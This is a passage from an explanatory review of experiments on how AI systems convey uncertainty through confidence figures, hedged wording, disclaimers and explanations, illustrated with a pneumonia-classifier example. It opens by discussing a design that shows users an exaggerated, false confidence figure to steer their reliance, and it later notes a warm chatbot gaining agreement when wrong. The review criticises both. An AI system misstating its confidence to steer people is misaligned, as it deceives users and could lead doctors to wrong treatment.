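The main objection to exaggerating the model's confidence is that the number shown is no longer true. A doctor who reads 91% might treat Patient B immediately instead of ordering another test. Exaggeration can therefore lead to the wrong treatment even if it makes diagnoses more accurate on average. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is currently unsuitable for practical use. Fregosi and colleagues argue that it may work as a nudge in simple settings but is risky where the stakes are high and people remain accountable for the decision.

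Exaggerating the model's confidence might also stop working over time. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration. Doctors who see outcomes would eventually notice that predictions labeled "91%" are right little more than half the time, and might then discount the accurate figures too. Telling doctors how often they were right when they overrode the model might reduce underreliance without misstating the model's confidence, though none of these experiments tested this.

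### What the number needs in order to help

A confidence figure can improve a decision if it is calibrated, the person knows something the model doesn't, and the person acts on it. These conditions don't matter equally. The table applies the formula for final accuracy to cases like Patient B's, where the screen shows 57%. The last column compares the result with the accuracy of accepting every prediction.

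| Situation | Model's real accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | Disagreements in which the doctor keeps their own answer | Final accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 57% | 70% | 100% | 70% | +13 points |
| The figure is too low | 80% | 70% | 100% | 70% | -10 points |
| The doctor has no extra knowledge | 57% | 50% | 100% | 50% | -7 points |
| The doctor seldom acts on the figure | 57% | 70% | 25% | 60% | +3 points |

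Doctors who ignore the model's stated confidence lose most of its benefit. But seeing it can leave them worse off if they act on it when it is miscalibrated, or if they have nothing better to replace the prediction with. Encouraging people to pay more attention to confidence is therefore risky until someone has ruled out both problems.

The doctor also needs a realistic idea of their own accuracy to know when to override a 57% prediction. *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) argues that people in general must judge their own performance accurately to decide whether to keep a decision or hand it over. Few doctors could say how often they are right about patients with low oxygen, a cough and a clear X-ray. A hospital could find out by recording each doctor's diagnosis before the model's prediction appears, then comparing both with the confirmed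 diagnosis at each level of confidence.

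## Does hedged wording lead people to rely on AI more appropriately?

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" usually makes people agree with an AI less often. This improves their decisions only if it reduces agreement with wrong advice enough to outweigh any drop in agreement with right advice. Experiments have found such an improvement when people could look up the answer themselves, and when researchers hedged only the wrong answers. Hedges based on a weak signal of whether an answer is correct, and warnings that cover every answer, have mostly reduced reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

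### Hedges on half the answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people in the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk in September 2023. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory, and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. These answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

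One group saw AI answers without hedges. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The last group had no AI. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw AI answers without hedges.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
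|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Said they had searched the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9%* |
| Intention to trust the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | |

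First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. People without the AI were about as accurate as those who saw first-person hedges, and they took less time per question than people who saw unhedged answers (1.6 minutes versus 2.1). The hedges therefore undid most of the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time, but they didn't make it worth using.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. With yes-or-no questions, their accuracy figures convert directly into rates of agreement:

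| Answers seen | Agreement when AI was right | Agreement when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 points and with right answers by about 3, which is fairly selective. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement by about 15 and 12 points, much closer to a general drop in reliance. Both kinds improved accuracy here because half the AI's answers were wrong. By the accuracy formula, a first-person hedge with these effects helps only if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers are right, and an impersonal one only if fewer than about 57% are. If 70% of the hedged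 answers had been right, first-person hedges would have made almost no difference to accuracy and impersonal ones would have lowered it by nearly 4 points.

These break-even points are rough because they assume people would react the same way to a better AI, and because the overall difference in accuracy between hedged and unhedged answers was not significant in either group.

### Why random hedges could help

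Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, and the hedges could not help people identify errors. There is some evidence, though, that they prompted people to check other sources. In the first-person group, 34% of responses to hedged answers involved an internet search, compared with 23% for unhedged answers, and people less often said they had based their final answer on the AI's. In the impersonal group, the rise in searching was not significant, but people spent longer on hedged answers (2.2 minutes against 1.8).

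First-person hedges also seem to have affected how people treated answers without them. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, while the group that never saw a hedge accepted 67% of wrong answers. Seeing a few answers open with "I'm not sure" may have made people more careful with everything the system produced. The two percentages come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

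People's reports of their own checking may be unreliable. In the three AI groups, 64% to 72% of responses cited the person's own reading of the linked sources, but people clicked a link in only 31% to 35% of cases. One participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

The benefit of a random hedge therefore depends on whether the decision-maker can check the prediction. A doctor with time to examine Patient B can act on "I'm not sure" even if the phrase is poorly calibrated, but a doctor who has to decide immediately can only accept or reject the prediction.

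### "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear"

The first-person hedge "I'm not sure" suggests a limitation of the system, while the impersonal "it's not clear" could mean that the medical evidence is mixed, in which case another source might be no better. When Kim and colleagues asked people why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). First-person wording might also make a warning stronger, because earlier research on persuasion found that first-person statements engage people more.

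The direct comparison gives this idea little support. Of the measures Kim and colleagues compared between the two hedged groups, only intention to trust the system differed significantly (2.91 for first-person hedges and 3.36 for impersonal ones). First-person hedges significantly affected agreement and accuracy compared with no hedges, and impersonal ones did not, but this doesn't establish that one works better than the other. The differences between the two hedged groups, 3 points in agreement and 5 in accuracy, could be due to chance.

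The first-person and impersonal hedges also differed in more than grammatical person. Some first-person hedges included "I would guess" or "I'd guess that", but none of the impersonal ones mentioned guessing. A guess sounds weaker than something that "seems" to be true, so this could explain part of any difference in the hedges' effects. To isolate the effect of person, an experiment would need pairs such as "I'm not certain" and "it's not certain", followed by the same words.

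Microsoft's recommendation to use first-person hedges is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Lowering people's intention to trust the system could also be a drawback where they already underuse good advice.

### Matching the hedge to the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tied the hedge to the model's internal confidence, so that it could indicate which answers were likely to be wrong. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific and showed them questions along with explanations of the answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probability. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers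 chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how often the answers were right. In the second, 179 people read explanations that opened with a phrase of low, medium or high confidence. The researchers also varied the length, which gave nine versions. People's estimates depended on the phrase, as intended, but longer explanations also made them more confident in the answer, even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate.

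Steyvers and colleagues then examined what happened when the wording matched the model's confidence, whether low, medium or high. People estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Random hedges cannot produce the second improvement. The models are now several generations old, but the result depends mainly on whether a model's confidence helps predict its errors, which developers can test for any model.

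The experiment mainly measured what people believed about the answers, so it doesn't show how often they agreed with right advice and how often with wrong advice. Rechkemmer and Yin's work on numerical confidence found that people can believe a prediction is more likely to be right without following it more often.

The effect of length is a problem for adaptive explanations. Patient B's explanation is longer than Patient A's because it has to describe the conflicting X-ray. If readers take length as a sign of quality, the extra sentence could weaken the warning it contains. A designer could keep the two explanations about equally long, or test whether people rate the longer one as more reliable.

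### What happens when the hedges are in the wrong place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared hedges that appeared only on errors with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI picks one of 24 similar pieces and places it. The 210 participants, all UK residents, were in five groups of about 42. They read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and judged whether to accept each placement. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

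| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. A precise description alone made people somewhat more selective, because they could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Adding hedges to the descriptions of about half of the wrong placements, and none of the right ones, lowered acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points and of right ones by only 5. People then judged the placements about as well as those who could see the board.

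No real system could hedge like this, because doing so requires knowing which answers are wrong. The more realistic version added a hedge whenever the entropy of the AI's stated beliefs about the pieces exceeded a threshold. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right placements by 18 points and of wrong ones by 7. Neither change was statistically significant, but a hedge should do the reverse and lower acceptance of wrong placements more than right ones.

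The accuracy formula implies that, with 36% of placements right, people would make the correct decision about 56% of the time with the description alone, 67% with the ideal hedges and 54% with the realistic ones. If the same acceptance rates applied to an AI that was right 70% of the time, the figures would be 68%, 71% and 57%. Badly placed hedges would therefore lower accuracy by about 11 percentage points with the better AI, compared with about 2 points with the weaker one.

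The realistic hedges failed because they gave almost no information about which placements were wrong. About 69% of hedged placements were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. When the AI hedged a correct placement, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. When it made an error without hedging, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because the lack of a hedge reassured people.

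This was a particularly hard test because, on the placements in the study, GPT-4.1's stated beliefs separated right from wrong no better than chance (a score of 0.5, compared with 0.65 over the full collection). But entropy was also a weak guide for the newer models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and its scores across the three models ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. Participants also only stated what they would do, and couldn't ask the AI a question and see its reply.

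The puzzle results can be reconciled with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that even random hedges raised accuracy. In the medical experiment, people who doubted an answer could search the internet. In the puzzle experiment, they had only the description. (Poelitz and colleagues summarise the earlier study as finding no improvement in accuracy, but the first-person hedges did produce one.)

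### A hedge on every answer

If every answer has a hedge, the hedge can't help people decide which answers to doubt. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that are right, $h_r$ the share of right answers with a hedge and $h_w$ the share of wrong answers with one. The probability that a hedged answer is right is then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{hedge}) = \frac{p\,h_r}{p\,h_r + (1-p)\,h_w}$$

Suppose 70% of a system's answers are right, and it hedges 20% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A hedged answer is then right 44% of the time and an unhedged one 82% of the time, so the hedge is useful. If the system hedges everything, $h_r$ and $h_w$ are both 1 and the formula reduces to $p$, so a hedged answer is right 70% of the time. A user who knew the system's overall accuracy would have assumed that without the hedge.

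A standing disclaimer may remind a new user that the system makes mistakes, but it gives no reason to check one answer before another. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two alternatives in an online experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT reasoning questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. A control group saw the advice unchanged. The other groups saw it with a disclaimer about relying on it, with the words the model was unsure of highlighted, or in an implicit form that left them to work out the answer from the reasoning.

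| Change to the advice | Main result |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Improved appropriate reliance on the LSAT questions but not the estimates |
| Highlighting on uncertain words | Had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the advice |
| Implicit answer | Helped people keep good answers of their own in both tasks, but took significantly longer |

The changes could significantly reduce overreliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Bo and colleagues conclude that the three designs were mostly ineffective at improving *appropriate* reliance. This is the uniform drop in reliance that the accuracy formula shows to be a problem. In some conditions, people's confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice.

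The disclaimer's success on the LSAT is surprising, since it was the simplest of the three and gave no information about individual answers. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, but they couldn't check a bean count in a similar way because beans in the jar were hidden. The LSAT task had only two questions, so the result may not hold for other questions.

A wider review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. In one study it covers, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited. For the pneumonia classifier, that would mean replacing "this prediction may be wrong"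 with a statement such as "this model is less accurate for patients with a clear X-ray", if testing had shown that to be true.

### The same hedge in different contexts

People interpret a hedge partly by comparing it with how the system usually talks. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed this with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…", but not the answer. They could either rely on the AI, which gained or lost them points, or look up the answer later for no points. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants, and the phrases came from the nine models in *Relying on the Unreliable*.

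In one experiment, each participant played with two AI agents. Both agents used the same moderately confident phrases, but one also used very confident phrases and the other also used doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57% of the time when the doubtful agent did. A phrase like "I think it's" apparently sounds more reassuring from a system that rarely sounds sure. Doctors might similarly come to read "probably" as a strong statement if their hospital's software hedged nearly everything.

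People also relied on moderately confident phrases more often for mathematics and algebra (59% to 60% of the time) than for philosophy, religion and law (50% to 53%). Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation.

Opening half of an agent's replies with a friendly phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by an average of only 1.7 points. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance depending on how competent people thought the agent was, but that figure compares people with different opinions of the same agent, so it doesn't measure the effect of a greeting.

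Players couldn't judge the answers because they were hidden, so the experiments can't show whether any of these changes made reliance more selective. They do show that a table of phrases and average probabilities can't fully predict how people will react. *Faithful* hedges, which match the model's internal confidence, can still have different effects in two systems. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also points out that experiments establish a cue's effect under controlled conditions, whereas real conversations contain a mixture of cues.

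There is little evidence on how repeated exposure affects reliance. Zhou and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people who had used an overconfident system still relied on it poorly after it became calibrated. Their own comparison covers 30 questions per agent. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Poelitz and colleagues typically took 20 to 24 minutes, which is too short to show whether people stop noticing hedges they see every day. A hospital could find out by recording each month how often doctors order another test after hedged and unhedged predictions.

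### Why trust is a poor way to choose the wording

Xu and colleagues (2025) tested low, medium and high levels of verbal uncertainty on 156 people who played a word game with an AI's help. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of how accurate the AI was. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a benefit of "appropriately expressed" uncertainty, but the same wording can't be equally appropriate for an accurate AI and an inaccurate one.

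A designer who chose the wording with the highest trust score would therefore give both systems a medium hedge. For individual predictions, the same approach would put "probably" before both Patient A's diagnosis and Patient B's. The performance result is more reassuring, but an overall game score doesn't measure people's use of right and wrong advice separately.

Kim and colleagues similarly found that the group with first-person hedges had the lowest intention to trust the system and was the only hedged group with a significant gain in accuracy. A company that had tested the three wordings only by questionnaire would have preferred impersonal hedges, or even no hedges, to the first-person hedges that improved accuracy most.

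A moderate hedge can also make a message more persuasive. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, 304 people in the United States rated how strongly they believed factual claims and opinions, read an AI response that varied in detail and confidence, and rated them again. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed people's beliefs most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides. When the AI expressed low confidence, people more often moved away from its position, and many of those who did had misunderstood which side it was on. A strong hedge can obscure the answer, so a report should state the predicted outcome clearly before qualifying it.

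### From doubt to checking

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that experiments often merge: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they still rely on it afterwards. Someone may also check a source and miss the error. Most of the studies they reviewed measured reliance but only assumed the doubt and checking before it.

Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied checking directly in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study of 145. They argue that cues such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to verify an AI agent's response, and they report positive effects on user experience. People who checked using the agent's own explanations reported lower trust and reliance than those who consulted the information sources, but found the process more seamless. Asisof and colleagues also emphasise that expertise helps people check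 efficiently and rely less on wrong answers.

People who check a chatbot's answers often can still miss its errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot. Yet they agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong. When the chatbot contradicted other sources, some people apparently trusted the chatbot.

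A hedge is therefore most useful when it comes with a check that is quick and likely to reveal an error. For Patient B, "I'm not sure, but this looks like pneumonia" leaves the doctor to work out what to do next, and rereading the same three findings would probably not help. If the AI also told the doctor to repeat the imprecise oxygen reading, that check would take a minute and could change the prediction.

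## Does explaining the cause of the uncertainty help more?

There is little experimental evidence so far that people decide better when they learn why a model is unsure, or which part of its answer is doubtful, than when they see only how unsure it is. People like these explanations, and one kind helps them predict the model's behavior. But in the two experiments that observed decisions, the explanations did not make people detectably better at telling right advice from wrong.

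There is still a good argument for explaining the cause of the uncertainty. The cause differs from patient to patient, so it might help separate the right predictions made at 57% confidence from the wrong ones, which the confidence figure can't do.

### What would change the confidence?

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, start from a question such as "Why is the model this confident, and not less than 45%?" Their software searches for a similar case $x'$ that answers it. If $x$ is the original case, $U$ the model's confidence score and $T$ the user's threshold, the software minimises

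$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_{1,w} + |U(x') - T|$$

The first term measures the size of the change to the inputs. The weights $w$ make a given change count for less in a feature that varies a lot between people. The second term keeps the new score close to the threshold. The new score must also lie on the other side of the threshold, and the predicted outcome must stay the same. This method can move the score in either direction, whereas earlier counterfactual methods for uncertainty looked only for a more certain version of the case.

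A doctor could ask why the model is 95% confident about Patient A and not below 90%. The answer would be that its confidence would drop to 88% without the cough. For Patient B, the second condition rules out removing the cough or the low oxygen, because either change would reverse the diagnosis. That leaves only a change to the X-ray. The method therefore can't show a doctor how easily an uncertain diagnosis would reverse, which is probably the most useful thing to know about it.

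The score in this work is the *margin*, the gap between the two highest probabilities, not the probability of the predicted outcome. For Patient B, the margin is 57% minus 43%, or 14%. In one example, the model predicts that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000, with a score of 57.8%, which corresponds to a probability of about 79%. If he were a manager, the score would be 30.1%, a probability of about 65%. A reader who mistook 30.1% for a probability would think the prediction was more likely wrong than right.

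### Understanding the model is not the same as deciding well

Le and colleagues ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 90 people in the United States. A logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 in one experiment and whether an employee would leave a company in the other. In each experiment, 30 people saw a table of counterfactual examples, 30 saw a graph of how the score changed as one feature varied, and 30 saw no explanation.

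In each of ten questions, participants saw three cases with the same predicted outcome and were asked which one the model would be most confident about. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information" scored zero.

In both experiments, the table and the graph each raised people's scores and their trust in the model (p < .005). The two formats did about equally well on understanding. The graph led to higher trust and satisfaction than the table in the income experiment but not in the other.

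The group without explanations was easy to beat because it saw no confidence scores. Guessing among three cases loses a point per question on average, so its members would have done best to decline every question. People with explanations could often look up the answer. In the income example, the table gives the model's score for a manager, a skilled specialist and a service worker, and a sample question is about three people with those occupations.

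Participants' comments suggest that many did treat the explanation as a lookup list. In one question, the lower an employee's daily pay rate was, the more confident the model was that the employee would leave. One participant had seen an example with a rate of 400 and had to choose among 200, 201 and 247. They picked 247 because it was closest to 400, although the trend pointed to 200.

Participants in these experiments didn't have to accept or reject a prediction. Working out that a shadow on the X-ray would raise the model's confidence to 95% is a different skill from diagnosing pneumonia. The rise in trust is also hard to judge, since the answers to the questions never depended on whether the model was right. Le and colleagues leave the effect on decisions to future work.

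### Explaining uncertainty in fact-checking

A direct test of decisions came in January 2026. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* covers the same experiment, so its correlation between trust and following the advice is not separate evidence.)

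The researchers recruited 208 people from six English-speaking countries through Prolific. Each person judged eight real claims, such as "A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas". For each claim, they saw a verdict of true or false from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, with a certainty percentage. They could click to read the two pieces of evidence the model had used. The model was right on four claims and wrong on four. Its certainty was above 50% for two of the claims it got right and two of those it got wrong.

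One group also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, written with CLUE and based on agreements and conflicts between phrases in the texts. Another saw an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

The researchers first asked people whether each claim was true. In a pilot with five people, participants read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

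| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction | 51.8% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| … when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| … when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| … when certainty was above 50% | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| … when certainty was below 50% | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

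The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's prediction (p = .164), and its effect did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right (p = .909). The second result matters more because a useful explanation should widen the gap between the second and third rows. That gap was 39 points with uncertainty explained, 37 with the verdict explained and 37 with neither. If a good decision means using a right prediction or setting aside a wrong one, the three groups made good decisions 70%, 68% and 69% of the time, respectively.

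The published statistics imply a margin of roughly 6 points either way on each difference between groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in overall use. "Do more research" was also a safe option. Someone who chose it every time would never have followed wrong advice, and nobody had to do the research or wait for the results.

People who had the uncertainty explained also responded least to the certainty score. They used confident predictions 12 points more often than uncertain ones, compared with 21 points in the group that saw only the score. The difference between the groups was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what we would expect if explanations made the score easier to act on.

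### "False, 31% certainty"

One of the claims was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The screen showed the verdict "False" with a certainty of 31%. The instructions described the score as the system's confidence that its verdict was correct, with 99% meaning very high confidence and 1% very low.

On a true-or-false question, a reader could reasonably conclude that the claim had a 31% chance of being false and therefore a 69% chance of being true. That reader would reverse the verdict, which was right. With two outcomes, a model never predicts the one it considers less likely.

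The model actually chose among three labels: true, false and not enough information. But the most probable of three labels must have a probability of at least 33.3%, so 31% can't be the probability of the verdict even then. Warren and colleagues based the score on predictive entropy over the three labels, and their description of the method gives no formula for turning entropy into a percentage. One possibility is to express entropy as a share of its maximum and subtract that from 100%:

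$$\text{certainty} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 3}$$

A model that gave "false" 73%, "true" 17% and "not enough information" 10% would then have a certainty of 31%. The researchers may not have used this formula, but it shows how an entropy score can make a fairly confident verdict look unlikely to be right.

Participants still used 47% of the predictions with low certainty, so they did not all take the number literally. But the people asked to judge an explanation of the uncertainty were using a figure that overstated how uncertain the predictions were.

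The design also limited how much any explanation could help. The researchers picked the claims so that half the confident verdicts and half the uncertain ones were wrong. Someone who used every confident prediction and researched every uncertain one would have decided well only 50% of the time. This separates the effects of certainty and correctness, but it also removes the main reason to pay attention to uncertainty. An explanation could help only by exposing a flaw in the reasoning or leading people to the right evidence.

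### Shading words and mapping arguments

Another approach is to show where in an answer the model is unsure. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, nearly all with a university degree and none in a medical job. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. They could also follow links in the answer or search the web. There were 48 people in each of four groups:

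| Group | Source of the uncertainty | Display |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | None | Answer only |
| Whole answer | The model's own estimate, from 0% to 100% | A bar |
| Reasoning step | The model's own estimate for each argument, then adjusted by software | A diagram of arguments for and against the answer |
| Word | The probability the model gave each word as it wrote | Red shading, with a slider to hide the weaker shades |

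The software set each word's shading by averaging the log-probabilities of its pieces, converting the average back into a probability and subtracting it from 1. A word in three pieces with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% would have an uncertainty of 29%. This score can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts, since a model may split its probability between "often" and "usually" even when it has little uncertainty about the medicine.

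Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, while the other two displays left it about the same. Agreement rose by about 6 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out. The result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers compared many measures, so it needs repeating.

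The diagram of reasoning steps reduced how much people checked. They searched the web on 25% of questions, down from 34%, and clicked a link on 32%, down from 56%. The size of the second drop is doubtful because the paper elsewhere reports link-clicking rates for this group of 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which can't average 32%.

Accuracy was 65.7% without any display of uncertainty, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with a single score. None of the differences was significant.

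People who saw the diagram searched less but did about as well. This may be because they searched more selectively, on 34% of the questions the AI had got wrong and 16% of those it had got right. People without uncertainty information showed no significant difference between the two. Searching also may not have helped much, because the questions were hard. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions wrong.

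These results can't establish whether words, steps or whole answers are the best level of detail, because the groups also differed in how the software calculated and displayed the uncertainty. The diagram also included arguments against the answer, which might reduce searching even without percentages. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each level needs its own method in practice, and they reviewed the displays by hand to remove obvious conflicts. That makes the study a realistic comparison of products, but the cause of any difference remains unclear.

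### When "confident" sounds like "already checked"

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues studied simpler signals on a much larger scale. In June 2025, 5,151 adults in the United States each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer about houseplants, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared alone or with one of five indicators: a confidence label, a more prominent confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

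Only the last of these gave a reason for doubt, for example that few sources list the same instructions. People who saw it gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 among people who saw the prominent confidence label. The difference is small and reflects only how informed people felt.

High-confidence indicators raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77. Correct answers were also rated higher than wrong ones by almost the same amount, 3.77 compared with 3.62. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Indicators may still be useful, since a doctor has to act before knowing whether the answer is correct. But the experiment collected only ratings, so it can't show whether indicators would improve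 decisions.

Interviews with eight chatbot users help explain why a number alone may mislead. Some took confidence to mean the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought a confident chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

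Explaining where the number comes from could correct the impression that someone has already weighed the evidence. For the pneumonia classifier, the explanation might read, "This figure comes from three findings. Nobody has reviewed them." But a good account of the conflicting evidence could also strengthen that impression.

### Why the effects are so weak

In the fact-checking experiment, participants probably relied mostly on the evidence. It was one click away, and all but three of the 208 participants opened some of it. The evidence often gave the answer outright. For the hotel claim, one passage stated that "the hotel is not actually real", and another that the claim was fabricated. Anyone who read these passages could judge the claim without knowing why the model was unsure. Explanations might matter more when the evidence is long, technical or missing, but every group in the experiment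 had access to the evidence.

Some of the explanations of uncertainty were also poor. The AI was only 35% certain that a scone can contain a third of a day's recommended calories. Its explanation gave three reasons, but all three increased its certainty, so none explained its doubt. Another explanation misquoted the claim it was about, turning 82% of gun owners into 18%. A third treated the shared words "expended to" and "invested in building" as a reason for doubt. The researchers had edited the texts lightly, mainly for structure and length. One participant found some of them "very contradictory". These failures are evidence against this way of generating explanations more than against explaining the cause of uncertainty. The pneumonia classifier has three known findings, so its explanation can identify the conflict exactly.

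The small number of cases is another weakness, and recruiting more people doesn't fix it. The fact-checking experiment used two claims for each combination of certainty and correctness, so one badly written explanation affected half the data for that combination. The medical experiment had eight questions, and the 5,151 people in the chatbot study judged variations on six answers. A result could depend on the quirks of a single claim, and averaging could hide an effect that exists for only some kinds of uncertainty.

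Explanations may also help and harm at the same time by replacing people's own checks. In the fact-checking experiment, people with either kind of explanation opened all the evidence much less often than people without one. Those who trusted the system more also reported using its explanations more (r = .26) and the evidence less (r = -.29). In the medical experiment, the diagram of arguments reduced searching. One person who saw it said the reason was that the AI had already summarised the key information.

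Reading a summary instead of the source can be a sensible way to save time, and people with explanations did not accept significantly more wrong advice in either experiment. Any harm depends on how well the skipped check reveals errors. Suppose that looking at the X-ray again reveals 80% of the 43 errors expected in 100 predictions like Patient B's. Doctors who look in 83% of cases would find about 29 of them, while doctors who look in 55% would find about 19. The explanation would have to expose ten errors by itself to make up the difference, unless doctors skipped the check mainly where the model was right.

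An explanation written from the model's inputs is unlikely to expose an error in those inputs. If the model has misread an X-ray with a faint shadow as clear, the sentence "the clear X-ray lowered the probability" repeats the mistake and makes it sound well reasoned. The doctor needs to see the image to catch it. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of people opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed external links only 10% to 28% of the time. A hospital could likewise show the X-ray beside the sentence about it.

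## How do doctors and other professionals respond to stated uncertainty?

Studies of clinicians suggest that expertise does not make people respond sensibly to an AI's stated confidence. In one large study, doctors trusted confident and uncertain predictions equally. In another, dermatologists seldom corrected their own wrong answers even when the AI gave them the right one with about 80% confidence. But few of these studies deliberately varied the confidence or its wording, so much of the evidence is indirect.

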